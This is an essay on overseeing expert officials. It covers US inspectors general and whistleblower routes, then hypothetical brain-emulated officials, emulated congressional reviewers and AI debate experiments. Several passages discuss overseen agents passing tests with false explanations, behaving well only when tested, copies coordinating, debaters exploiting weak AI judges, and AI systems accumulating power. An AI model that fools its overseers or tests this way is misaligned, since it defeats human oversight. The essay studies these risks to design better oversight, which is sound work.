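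The administration argues that the old system was itself political. A spokesperson for the White House budget office said the inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan" and had sometimes lied to the public, but gave no evidence. The office also withheld money from the council that supports inspectors general, which temporarily closed websites where whistleblowers could file complaints, until pressure from Congress and the public secured some of the funds.

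Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had obviously broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them. She found that they had not shown irreparable harm and that Trump could dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice. The notice rule gives Congress time to object but does not stop a president from dismissing an inspector general. Congress may struggle to add much stronger protection after the Supreme Court's 2026 rulings on removal.

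### Vacancies and replacements

By October 2025, more than three-quarters of the inspector general posts that require Senate confirmation were empty. *OIG Nominees Confirmed in 2025* (For 250 More) reports that the Senate then confirmed several nominees, leaving 21 of these posts vacant. In May, Government Executive (2026) reported that most of the people confirmed had previously worked in a Trump administration, though the newer nominees generally had experience in an inspector general's office.

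Some replacements had worked for the person they now oversee. Cheryl Mason, the VA's inspector general, had been a senior adviser to its secretary. Staff told NOTUS, in *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, that she had removed passages about the loss of primary care doctors from a report, and had stopped issuing early public alerts after the secretary's office complained about them. Mason confirmed that she had ended the alerts, which she considered burdensome and ineffective. She told staff that the passages were outside the report's scope. She also said her office was still independent and that she alone made its final decisions. A White House spokesperson called Trump's nominees highly qualified and said the president was restoring integrity to the government.

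The inspectors general of cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than the average for the same months of 2020 to 2024. Investigative reports fell by a quarter. Some employees told NOTUS that colleagues were afraid to raise problems, but the offices had also lost many staff. The Treasury's main inspector general's office, for instance, shrank from 224 employees in 2024 to 156 in 2026. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 probably contributed too.

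In November 2026 the Senate was considering six more nominees for inspector general, at the Interior, Education, State and Housing departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. Republicans were due to lose their Senate majority in January. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), the Interior nominee, Dennis Kirk, co-wrote a chapter of Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term. A Democratic congressman said Kirk had been working in the Interior inspector general's office before his nomination. Kirk promised independent oversight, and the Republican chair of the committee called him well qualified.

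Mark Priebe, the Education nominee, was a senior official in the department's Office of Inspector General before he became its acting head in December 2025. The GAO ruled in September 2026 that he had used the acting title unlawfully for four months. He left the agency when Trump nominated him, and Rocque, whom Trump had removed the year before, became acting inspector general again.

### How an intelligence complaint reaches Congress

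Intelligence officers cannot simply show a secret document to a member of Congress. Since 1998 the law has given them a protected route for an "urgent concern", meaning a serious problem or breach of the law in an intelligence activity. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community describes the steps:

1. An employee or contractor gives the complaint to the inspector general.
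2. The inspector general decides whether it is an urgent concern and, within 14 days, whether it appears credible.
3. If it is both, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who must forward it to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

If the complaint isn't urgent, the process ends. If it is urgent but doesn't appear credible, the whistleblower may still take it to the committees through the inspector general, following the director's security guidance.

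The route depends on the director even when the complaint concerns the director or the president. In 2019 the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting director held it back for weeks after the Justice Department advised that the complaint did not meet the legal definition. Congress received it in late September, and the House impeached Trump that December. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

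In May 2025 a whistleblower filed a complaint alleging that Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, had restricted access to classified information for political reasons, and that her legal office had failed to report a possible crime. In June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The whistleblower could still take the complaint to Congress, but lawmakers did not see it until February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026).

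Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that congressional leaders had to negotiate for six months to get the complaint. The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. Her office denied the allegations and said it had not withheld the complaint, blaming the delay on the government shutdown and a long legal review of its classified details. Republican leaders accepted Gabbard's account of the complaint's credibility.

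By then Christopher Fox, a former adviser to Gabbard, had become the inspector general. He told lawmakers that he would probably not have considered the complaint urgent, in which case it would never have reached them. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump dismissed as the Interior Department's inspector general in 2025, objected to Fox's appointment. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt (2026) also criticised Gabbard for placing Dennis Kirk, then one of her advisers, in the inspector general's office two weeks after the whistleblower reportedly first contacted it. Greenblatt did not claim to know the facts of the complaint, and he praised Johnson's independence.

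Johnson's finding is a good reason to doubt the allegation about Gabbard. But it doesn't explain why the complaint took so long to reach Congress, since the law lets lawmakers see an urgent complaint even if it appears weak. Legal review of highly classified material may have been slow. However, Gabbard's office controlled the security guidance for a complaint about her, and lawmakers had no easy way to tell caution from obstruction. Gabbard left office in June 2026 (Schmad, *Gabbard spotlights Fauci, COVID-origin questions in final act as intelligence chief*, 2026).

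Between October 2025 and March 2026 Fox's office handled seven complaints submitted as urgent concerns. It decided that three were not urgent and that two came from people who could not use the process. One whistleblower withdrew, and one case was still open, so none had reached Congress by this route. The published summaries give plausible reasons for these decisions. One complaint, for example, was judged to be an employment dispute. But the office also reported substantial delays in getting information from the intelligence agencies. It has a legal right to their records but no direct connection to most of their computer systems, so it often has to ask for files from units that the people under investigation may run.

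## Which lessons carry over to emulated officials?

An emulated official's whole mind would be stored as files, and whoever controlled the computer could copy it, pause it or run it again from an earlier moment. No overseer has ever been able to do this with a human expert, and an inspector general may struggle even to get a human official's files. Some ways of overseeing people might therefore work better on emulations, but others rely on human limits that an emulation would not share.

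### How an emulated official would differ from a human one

A computer that ran an official's brain at five times its natural speed would give the official five days to think for every day that passed in the legislature. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, expects its members to work perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience. Employers could keep an official working almost without a break by starting a fresh copy of the rested official for each shift and ending it afterwards, but whatever each copy learned would be lost.

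An emulated official running at five times human speed would experience 840 hours in a calendar week. A human official works about 40 hours in that time, so a series of fresh copies could do 21 times as much work.

Copying also makes expertise easier to supply. An agency could train one bank supervisor and then install copies in fifty state regulators. An emulation would not have to retire at 65 or die, although Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few centuries of experience. Engineers might also make an emulation cleverer than the person copied, but Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for more than a limited set of useful tweaks.

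### Cost, speed and timing

Nobody has yet emulated even a fly. A video shared in September 2026 showed a simulated fly brain playing a music game, but *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) explains that the simulation's maker had trained it on one track and that it hardly used what the fly saw. The closest thing to a human emulation is a 2024 simulation from Fudan University in China, described in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons 2026). It had 86 billion simplified neurons, with connections estimated from a coarse brain scan, and ran at 1/120 of natural speed.

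Schons guesses that the first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, if researchers first succeed with much smaller brains. The date could be off by 20 to 50 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Copying a particular official, memories included, would be a further, more speculative step.

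*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, mainly to hold the state of its connections in memory. In the middle of that range, an emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour to run, so running one official all year would cost roughly $350 million. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 such emulations. These figures are rough, and the AI model Claude drafted most of the appendices behind them.

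According to the memo, a simulation can run at most about five times as fast as a human. It advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each step, and the calculation takes about 11. At ten times, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation.

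Hanson imagines a much faster world, in which specialised hardware makes emulations cheap and the economy doubles every few weeks. According to *Variations*, a chapter of the book, the first emulations run at about human speed, but most soon run at between 250 and 4,000 times that. The table shows what both speeds would mean for some intervals in human oversight.

| Time that passes for the overseer | Time for an official at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
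|---|---|---|
| One night (12 hours) | 2.5 days | 1.4 years |
| The 7 days an agency head has to send Congress a report of a flagrant problem | 5 weeks | 19 years |
| The 6 months between the Fed chair's regular appearances in Congress | 2.5 years | 500 years |
| A Fed governor's 14-year term | 70 years | 14,000 years |

An emulated central banker running at 1,000 times human speed could become too inflexible for the job between one hearing and the next. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that Hanson gives his book on emulations less than one chance in a thousand of being completely accurate. The book assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, which already looks wrong.

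The LessWrong memo predicts the reverse order, with AI arriving first. It estimates that AI that matches people across the board will probably arrive within five to ten years, and that emulation would then take at least several more months and more likely over a year. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for laboratory neurons to mature and test the method on mice. By then, AI would do most mental work far more cheaply than emulations could, so an emulated official would make sense only where people specifically wanted a human mind.

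One reason to want an emulation is the hope that it would keep human values, which the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) also described. The memo disputes this. Common drugs and small genetic differences change how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone on long-term medication, or worse. Researchers can also see more of what happens inside AI language models than inside emulations, and will have tested the language models far more. These are good reasons not to assume that an emulation is trustworthy, but they don't show that the AI would be.

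### When all the checks fail together

A gap in expertise is bounded if overseers can still judge performance for themselves, and radical if they cannot. Rost explains why this difference matters using three parts of accountability identified by the political scientist Mark Bovens. Transparency means outsiders can see what an institution does and why, answerability means it must justify itself to someone, and sanctions are the penalties for doing badly.

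When the knowledge gap is bounded, one of these safeguards can make up for another. For example, a central bank that explains itself badly still has to face a committee. But all three fail at once when the gap is radical. Legislators would find even full minutes of the bank's meetings useless, because they could not tell a good answer from a bad one, and they would not know whom to replace.

This untested argument is about a hypothetical superintelligent AI. It is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical when overseers can no longer judge well enough to keep the checks working. It remains open whether any real official would pass that point. Some sanctions also don't require overseers to judge performance. Rost describes how Rome appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and anyone could tell when that time was up. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt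 with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. But a dictator had to live among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

An unenhanced emulation should fall on the bounded side. It reasons as a person does, so another person could follow its work given enough time. The checking may also be affordable. If checking an hour's work takes an hour, 21 full-time human specialists could check everything the official produced at five times human speed. At $200 an hour, they would cost $168,000 a week, compared with $6.7 million for the chips. At 1,000 times human speed, the same job would take 4,200 specialists.

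Experience is harder to deal with than volume. An official running at five times human speed would have a century of experience in bank failures after twenty calendar years. A person might still be able to follow each step of its reasoning, but some steps might rest on knowledge that takes longer than a human career to acquire. That gap could become radical in practice, even though the official was no cleverer than the person copied. Rost doesn't consider this case.

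An enhanced emulation might pass the limit sooner, because some of its steps could be beyond any human. To watch for this, overseers could give human specialists a random sample of decisions each year, with unlimited time, and record the share they could reconstruct. A fall in that share would be a warning. Nobody has tried such a test on any official, and a clever official might pass it by writing explanations that people could follow but that were not its real reasons.

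### Are cleverer agents more dangerous?

Hanson's blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* argues that the economics of delegation gives little support to fears of runaway agents. It replies to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worried that AI systems would pursue whatever is easy to measure and gain influence until people lost control. Agents can get extra pay because nobody sees everything they do, and economists call this pay an "agency rent". Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work an agent does. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and the losses in their models are still modest. Hanson suspects that a twelve-year-old monarch, for example, would be better off with cleverer advisers.

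Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that these models rarely include an agent who is cleverer than the principal. They searched at length and asked several specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was the worse reasoner. In these models, the principal also usually knows every action open to the agent, and courts usually enforce the contract. Small changes in the assumptions can change the results. Carlier and Davidson concluded only that existing models are little help in answering the question, not that Christiano was right. They also pointed out that Christiano's story needs only ordinary rents, which AI systems could save and later use to gain power.

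Hanson dismissed this kind of reply as a generic excuse, since no body of research covers every combination of assumptions. But a gap in ability is the main feature of the case in dispute. The sea-wall example, in which a perfectly rational agent faces an equally rational principal, is little guide to what happens when one of them is much cleverer. The comparison with a young monarch is also limited, because the monarch can consult rival advisers and will grow up.

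Hanson's case is stronger for unenhanced emulations, which fit the existing models fairly well. But his own list of things that make delegation harder includes agents who can easily coordinate, and copies of one person might coordinate very easily. Copying could also help the overseer. Carlier and Davidson note that more competition between agents lowers their rents, and an agency that could copy any of several good candidates would not depend on any one of them.

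### Judging results

Judging human officials by their results worked when they made many similar decisions and the results came quickly. An emulated official would make more decisions. If it did 21 times as much work as a human, it could take 12 years instead of 250 to build up a record long enough to rule out a 1-in-1,000 risk of disaster.

Running an official faster would not make the world move faster, however. If interest rates take two years to have their full effect, an emulated central banker running at five times human speed would wait ten years of its own time to learn whether it had been right. Fifty copies would not give fifty times the evidence either, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

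Overseers might be able to test emulated officials in simulated crises instead of waiting for real ones. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they cannot tell from reality. He thinks this would make them especially reliable in unusual situations, because they would suspect a test. At the memo's prices, 3,000 different one-hour crises would cost about $24 million. Someone would still have to invent realistic crises and know what a good response looked like, and an enhanced official might recognise the tests and behave well only in them.

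### Checking procedure

Procedural checks helped when outsiders had time to read the reasons and somebody could act on their objections. An emulated official could easily meet any demand for reasons, but it could also write more than outsiders have time to read. During a 60-day comment period, an official running at five times human speed would have the equivalent of 300 days to draft its reply, while a campaign group with three volunteers would still have 60. Companies have used long technical comments to overwhelm agencies, and an emulated official could do the same to its critics.

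Written reasons may also be false, as Wilbur Ross's probably were. Hanson suggests archived copies could clarify what an emulation knew and intended. A court could start up a copy saved the week before a decision and question it before it had prepared a defence. But that copy would have the same motives for lying as the original, and courts would have to decide whether it had a right to silence. The copy could help most with simple questions of fact, such as whether the official had seen a particular report.

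### Inspection

The audits in Gujarat improved partly because engineers could repeat a reading at the same chimney. Inspectors might similarly be able to repeat an emulated official's decision by restoring a saved copy and giving it the same papers. They could then change one detail, such as the name of the bank asking for a licence, and see whether the answer changed. They can't do this with a human official, who would remember the first attempt. An inspector would need little technical knowledge to notice that the official had approved one bank and refused an otherwise identical one. This extends the Gujarat result to a very different setting, and nobody has tried it.

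Inspection would still depend on access. Key FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had changed MCAS, and an agency could similarly alter an emulation after inspectors had approved it. Inspectors would need a secure record of every change and every copy, kept by someone other than the agency. A complete recording of the official's brain activity would not be a substitute because, according to the LessWrong memo, the effects of changes to a brain would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to a human-designed AI system.

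### Insiders

A whistleblower is useful because she knows the work but doesn't share her colleagues' motives. A copy of the official would also know the work, but would start with exactly the same motives as the original. Hanson expects copies of one person to trust each other more than identical twins do, and thinks favouritism among them would be a worse problem than family favouritism is now. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, goes further, arguing that competition would favour groups of related copies who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group.

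Even copies with no loyalty to each other would be a poor source of inside reports, because they would tend to make the same choice. Suppose each member of an office has a 20% chance of reporting an unlawful programme. The chance that at least one reports it is 89% if ten people decide independently, but still 20% if ten copies all decide alike. If all ten copies complained, an overseer should treat their complaints as closer to one report than to ten.

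Copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, but nobody knows how quickly. Meanwhile, an agency could staff each office with copies of several different people, or keep some humans there. It could also copy people who had once reported wrongdoing and suffered for it. That might work very well, but if such a person had a blind spot, the copies in every office would share it.

### Dismissal

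Dismissing a human official works if the overseer knows when to do it, can find a replacement and can enforce the decision. Stopping an emulation would be technically simple for whoever controlled its hardware, but the overseer would have to know where every copy was. If the emulation headed the agency that ran the government's computers, the government would have to ask that agency to shut down its own leader. Restoring a copy saved a year earlier would not count as a replacement, because the same person would probably make the same mistake again.

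Overseers might also hesitate to use the power because, unlike dismissing a human governor, stopping an emulation for good might amount to killing someone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that many moral practices rest on assumptions about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. A legislature could avoid the problem by promising every dismissed emulation a retirement. Hanson thinks this would cost very little if retired emulations ran slowly, because slower emulations need less expensive hardware. On the memo's figures it would cost much more, since even a slow emulation needs the full amount of memory.

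Fixed terms, like those of the Roman dictators, would spare overseers from judging performance. Legislators would have to define the term in either calendar time or the time the official experiences, since a 14-year term at five times human speed gives the official 70 years in the job. Ending the term would achieve little if nobody else could do the work. Rost warns that legislatures may keep giving new tasks to a very capable authority because it did well at the last one. Each transfer might be sensible and lawful, but as human experts in those fields retired, there would be fewer people to take the work back.

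## Would emulated staff close the gap for human overseers?

A legislature that cannot keep up with an emulated official could employ its own emulations. Suppose a finance committee oversees an emulated bank supervisor running at five times human speed. The committee's emulated analysts would run at the same speed, read the supervisor's decisions as it made them and question it immediately. Each week they would give members a few pages in plain language, with a recommendation and the main reason to doubt it. The members would still decide what to do.

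Congress's support agencies already supply human experts on similar terms. A Pentagon office of the 1960s is a closer precedent. Its analysts worked for one civilian leader and helped him challenge officers who knew far more about war than he did.

### McNamara's analysts

Robert McNamara left the presidency of the Ford Motor Company to become US secretary of defense in January 1961. Military officers planned in terms of missions and weapons, while civilians drew up budgets by category, such as personnel or construction. This made it hard for the secretary to find out what a different set of forces would cost. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the secretary's office, McNamara and his comptroller, Charles Hitch, recruited young analysts from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their method, systems analysis, was to define a goal, list the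 ways of reaching it and compare what each would cost and achieve. In 1965 McNamara gave them a separate office under Alain Enthoven, an economist.

In August 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's most senior officers, sent McNamara advice on nuclear forces but disagreed about how many of each major weapon to buy. He asked them to reconsider, and they sent back the same disagreements. Hitch's analysts then calculated that the larger forces the services wanted would cost an extra $10 billion and destroy few additional targets. For the price of 45 more B-52 bombers, the country could buy 250 well-protected missiles or six submarines carrying 16 missiles each. McNamara later capped the force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 630 B-52s and 41 submarines.

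The analysts could sometimes check a service's work by noticing what it had left out, without knowing more about bombers than the Air Force did. In *Oral History Transcript*, Enthoven (1968) recalled a neat Navy calculation of how many missile submarines the country needed, which left out the Air Force's nuclear weapons.

His best example concerns a system for shooting down Soviet missiles. McNamara told Enthoven and the Secretary of the Army to agree on their calculations or write down exactly where they disagreed and how much it mattered. They began with dozens of disputes, most of which made little difference. The important one was whether the Soviet Union would respond with decoys and extra warheads, which would make the defence useless. The Army had relied on official forecasts of Soviet forces made on the assumption that the United States would build no such defence. Nobody had pointed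 this out until McNamara spotted it from his staff's calculations. Enthoven's office then made the Army work out the results with and without a Soviet response.

McNamara also insisted on seeing every study done in the department. Enthoven had advised against it because he feared the services would pressure the authors to distort their work. McNamara told his staff that keeping the studies honest was their job.

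### What the critics said

Many officers objected that the analysts had no experience of war. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that Enthoven once answered an Air Force general, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The reply was fair for nuclear war but poor for ships and aircraft, which officers had used in combat for decades. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who created the Navy's nuclear submarines, complained to Congress in 1968 that civilians had even refused an escort ship a second gun. Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022) reproduces part of a 1967 hearing in which Senator Henry Jackson pressed Enthoven about the TFX, an aircraft that McNamara wanted both the Air Force and the Navy to fly. Jackson doubted that one design could suit both. In 1968, Congress refused to fund production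 of the Navy's version.

The analysts also made a serious mistake about conventional forces. McNamara and Enthoven calculated, over the Joint Chiefs' objections, that the United States could fight in Southeast Asia, reinforce Europe and still handle a small emergency elsewhere. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, and a week later the Communists launched the Tet offensive in South Vietnam. The active forces had almost nothing to spare beyond Vietnam. McNamara told the president that the 332 aircraft replacing those sent to Korea were "cats and dogs".

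Over time the analysis also became less honest on both sides. The services learned to produce figures that supported what they already wanted, and one Air Force general joked, "Our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost." Military leaders thought many of the secretary's own papers likewise justified decisions he had already made. Roland McKean, whose book with Hitch inspired the reforms, had feared that the system could concentrate control, suppress alternatives and neglect uncertainty, according to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019).

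McNamara's office is good evidence that a small expert staff can help a layperson find the weak point in an expert's case. But McNamara was unusually good with figures, wanted to challenge the services and had the authority to overrule them. A legislature has hundreds of members who disagree about what they want. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) warned that the Pentagon might be a poor guide even to the government's civilian programmes, where politics mattered more.

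### How many reviewers, and at what price?

If reviewing an official's work takes a tenth as long as doing it, two full-time people can almost keep up with an emulation that runs at five times human speed and does 840 hours of work a week. At 1,000 times human speed, reviewing its work takes 420 people.

Congress could hire 420 reviewers, since the GAO, its audit agency, has about eight times that many staff, but they would be too slow. While one of them spent an eight-hour day on a decision, the official would have another 333 days to act on it. The committee could make the official wait for approval, but would then lose most of the benefit of the official's speed. Very fast officials would therefore need emulated reviewers mainly because of the delay from human review, and less because of the amount of work.

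The 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour for running an emulation covers renting about 20,000 AI chips for one hour. The same chips could run the emulation at up to five times human speed, so an hour's worth of work at human speed would cost as little as $8,000. Scanning a brain and building the model would cost billions more. The table compares five such analysts, running all year at top speed, with the GAO's budget and staff. The GAO figures come from *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, by its acting head, Brown (2026).

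| | GAO, fiscal year 2026 | Five emulated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $903 million | $1.75 billion |
| Hours of work per week | 134,000 | 4,200 |
| Cost per hour of work | about $130 | about $8,000 |

The five analysts would cost almost twice as much as the GAO and do about 3% as much work. A committee with only one official to watch would need a tenth of one analyst's time, which would cost about $35 million a year. Two people at the GAO's average cost could do the same review for less than $600,000.

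Human reviewers are therefore far cheaper than emulated ones at the only speed for which there is a cost estimate. Emulated reviewers become necessary only at speeds that the hardware in that estimate could not reach. If specialised hardware made emulations both fast and cheap, as Hanson imagines, they could become cheaper than people.

Congress also argues about much smaller sums. In November 2026, Senate Republicans proposed $860 million for the GAO, while a House bill would cut its funding by a quarter (Heller 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). The House cut, about $200 million, would pay for one emulated analyst for seven months.

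AI is a cheaper way than emulation to get through more work, because the chips needed for one emulation could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. The GAO already uses AI and plans to use more in its audits. Brown expects this to speed up the work and free auditors for harder tasks as the office shrinks. The GAO shares what it learns with Congress's other offices through a working group on AI.

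### Judging with AI help

The closest evidence on emulated staff comes from experiments in which AI systems help people judge questions they know little about. In the most common design, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks an answer. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, as a hostile economist does with a central bank.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false belief about their subject. In the debate condition, participants chose between two statements, read three short rounds of argument between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Other participants questioned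 a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it.

| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one person judging | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but people who judged alone were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Groups did better, although the researchers worked out the group votes afterwards from individual answers. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. People who were very confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only about a quarter of people were that confident.

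The result for the single adviser suggests that people could not tell when it was defending the wrong answer, even though they could ask it questions. A committee with one team of emulated analysts would have the same difficulty if the team were mistaken or dishonest. The result does not mean that an honest adviser is useless, since this adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 without being able to read the scientific articles that the AI systems could cite. Debate also helped these judges, who were in roughly the same position as a busy legislator.

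Debate was less reliable when the judge was an AI model. Carro and colleagues found that it raised the accuracy of one fairly strong model, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. But the arguments misled a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 48%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps a weak AI judge only when the critic gives it a "usable advantage". Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment that trained debaters to persuade a weaker AI judge on mathematical problems. The judge became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit its weaknesses. Emulated analysts whose jobs depended on persuading a committee might learn to do the same.

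The researchers already knew the answers to all these questions. Nobody can run the same test on decisions that no human can check, so the experiments provide little evidence about a radical gap in knowledge.

### Who would oversee the staff?

Emulated analysts would be experts with their own aims, so members would have to check them too. The table shows how many hours a week this would take if each round of review took a tenth as long as the one before.

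| Hours per week | Official at 5 times human speed | At 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| The official's work | 840 | 168,000 |
| Staff review of the official | 84 | 16,800 |
| Review of that staff | 8.4 | 1,680 |
| Third round | – | 168 |
| Fourth round | – | 16.8 |

With the slower official, a member could check the staff in about one day a week. With the faster one, there would be three layers of staff between the official and the member. If each layer had a 90% chance of passing on a serious problem, members would hear about it 73% of the time, compared with 90% for the slower official.

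The best reply is that staff are easier to oversee than officials. An analyst cannot close a bank, so her mistakes do less harm. Members could also give her cases whose answers they already know, such as an old bank failure with the names changed. If she missed the warning signs, they would learn something about her work without having to follow her reasoning. But an analyst who recognised the old case could pass and still do poor work on new ones.

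Another possibility is to emulate the overseers themselves. A copy of the committee's chair would start with the chair's aims, and at five times human speed it could spend five years studying bank supervision in one calendar year. The ally principle suggests that the chair could safely delegate a good deal to such an analyst. However, the scanning methods that could most plausibly capture a whole human brain would destroy it, so a serving chair could not be copied and stay in office. The committee would have to rely on copies of former members who had agreed to be scanned after death. Years of reading banks' files might also change a copy's outlook, as years inside a bank can change a human examiner's. A copy of a chair who had never wanted to look closely at banks probably wouldn't want to either.

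### Loyalty and shared mistakes

Emulated analysts might side with emulated officials. They would have no obvious reason to do so on bank capital, just as human auditors don't side with human bankers merely because both are human. But they would have a reason on questions such as how many emulations may hold office or what happens to an emulation after dismissal. A committee could keep those questions for human staff.

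Shared blind spots are harder to avoid, especially if the analysts are copies of the official or of one another. In a relevant test, Carro and colleagues put AI judges in panels of seven, gave each judge either a true or a false belief about the subject, and let them discuss a debate they had read. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers.

| Panel of seven AI judges | Gave up a correct answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
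|---|---|---|
| All copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Several different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The copies' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. In smaller panels of three copies, requiring the judges to agree lowered their accuracy. The judges were language models whose beliefs the researchers had written into their instructions, so human emulations might behave differently. Still, a committee would be wise to choose analysts copied from several people and let them disagree in writing.

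It could go further and set up rival teams, one to defend the official's decision and one to attack it. McNamara did much the same when he made Enthoven and the Army settle their calculations together, and the debate experiments support the idea. Rivalry does not help when both teams make the same mistake. If every analyst had learned banking from the same textbooks, for example, a team of outsiders with less training might be more likely to notice what the textbooks left out.

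### Deciding from summaries

Even with excellent staff, members would have to decide from a few pages. Enthoven's answer was that analysis should be the "servant of judgment". When his staff were unsure of a figure, they often did the calculation with a low value, a high value and the most likely one. If all three gave the same answer, the secretary could ignore that figure. If they didn't, he knew where he had to use his own judgement. Emulated staff could do this for a committee. Its members might not understand a bank's risk model, but they could form a view on whether house prices might fall by a fifth, once they knew that the bank's survival depended on it.

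Whoever writes the summary also chooses which question to put to the members. Schlesinger (1967), in *On Relating Non-Technical Elements to System Studies*, thought that system studies always contained hidden assumptions about politics and society, and that the main trouble came when leaders moved from the study to a decision. Rival teams could expose some of these assumptions by each writing a page on what the other had assumed.

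None of this helps if members do not read what their staff give them. Few senators read past the summary of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, and faster analysts would probably not have changed that.
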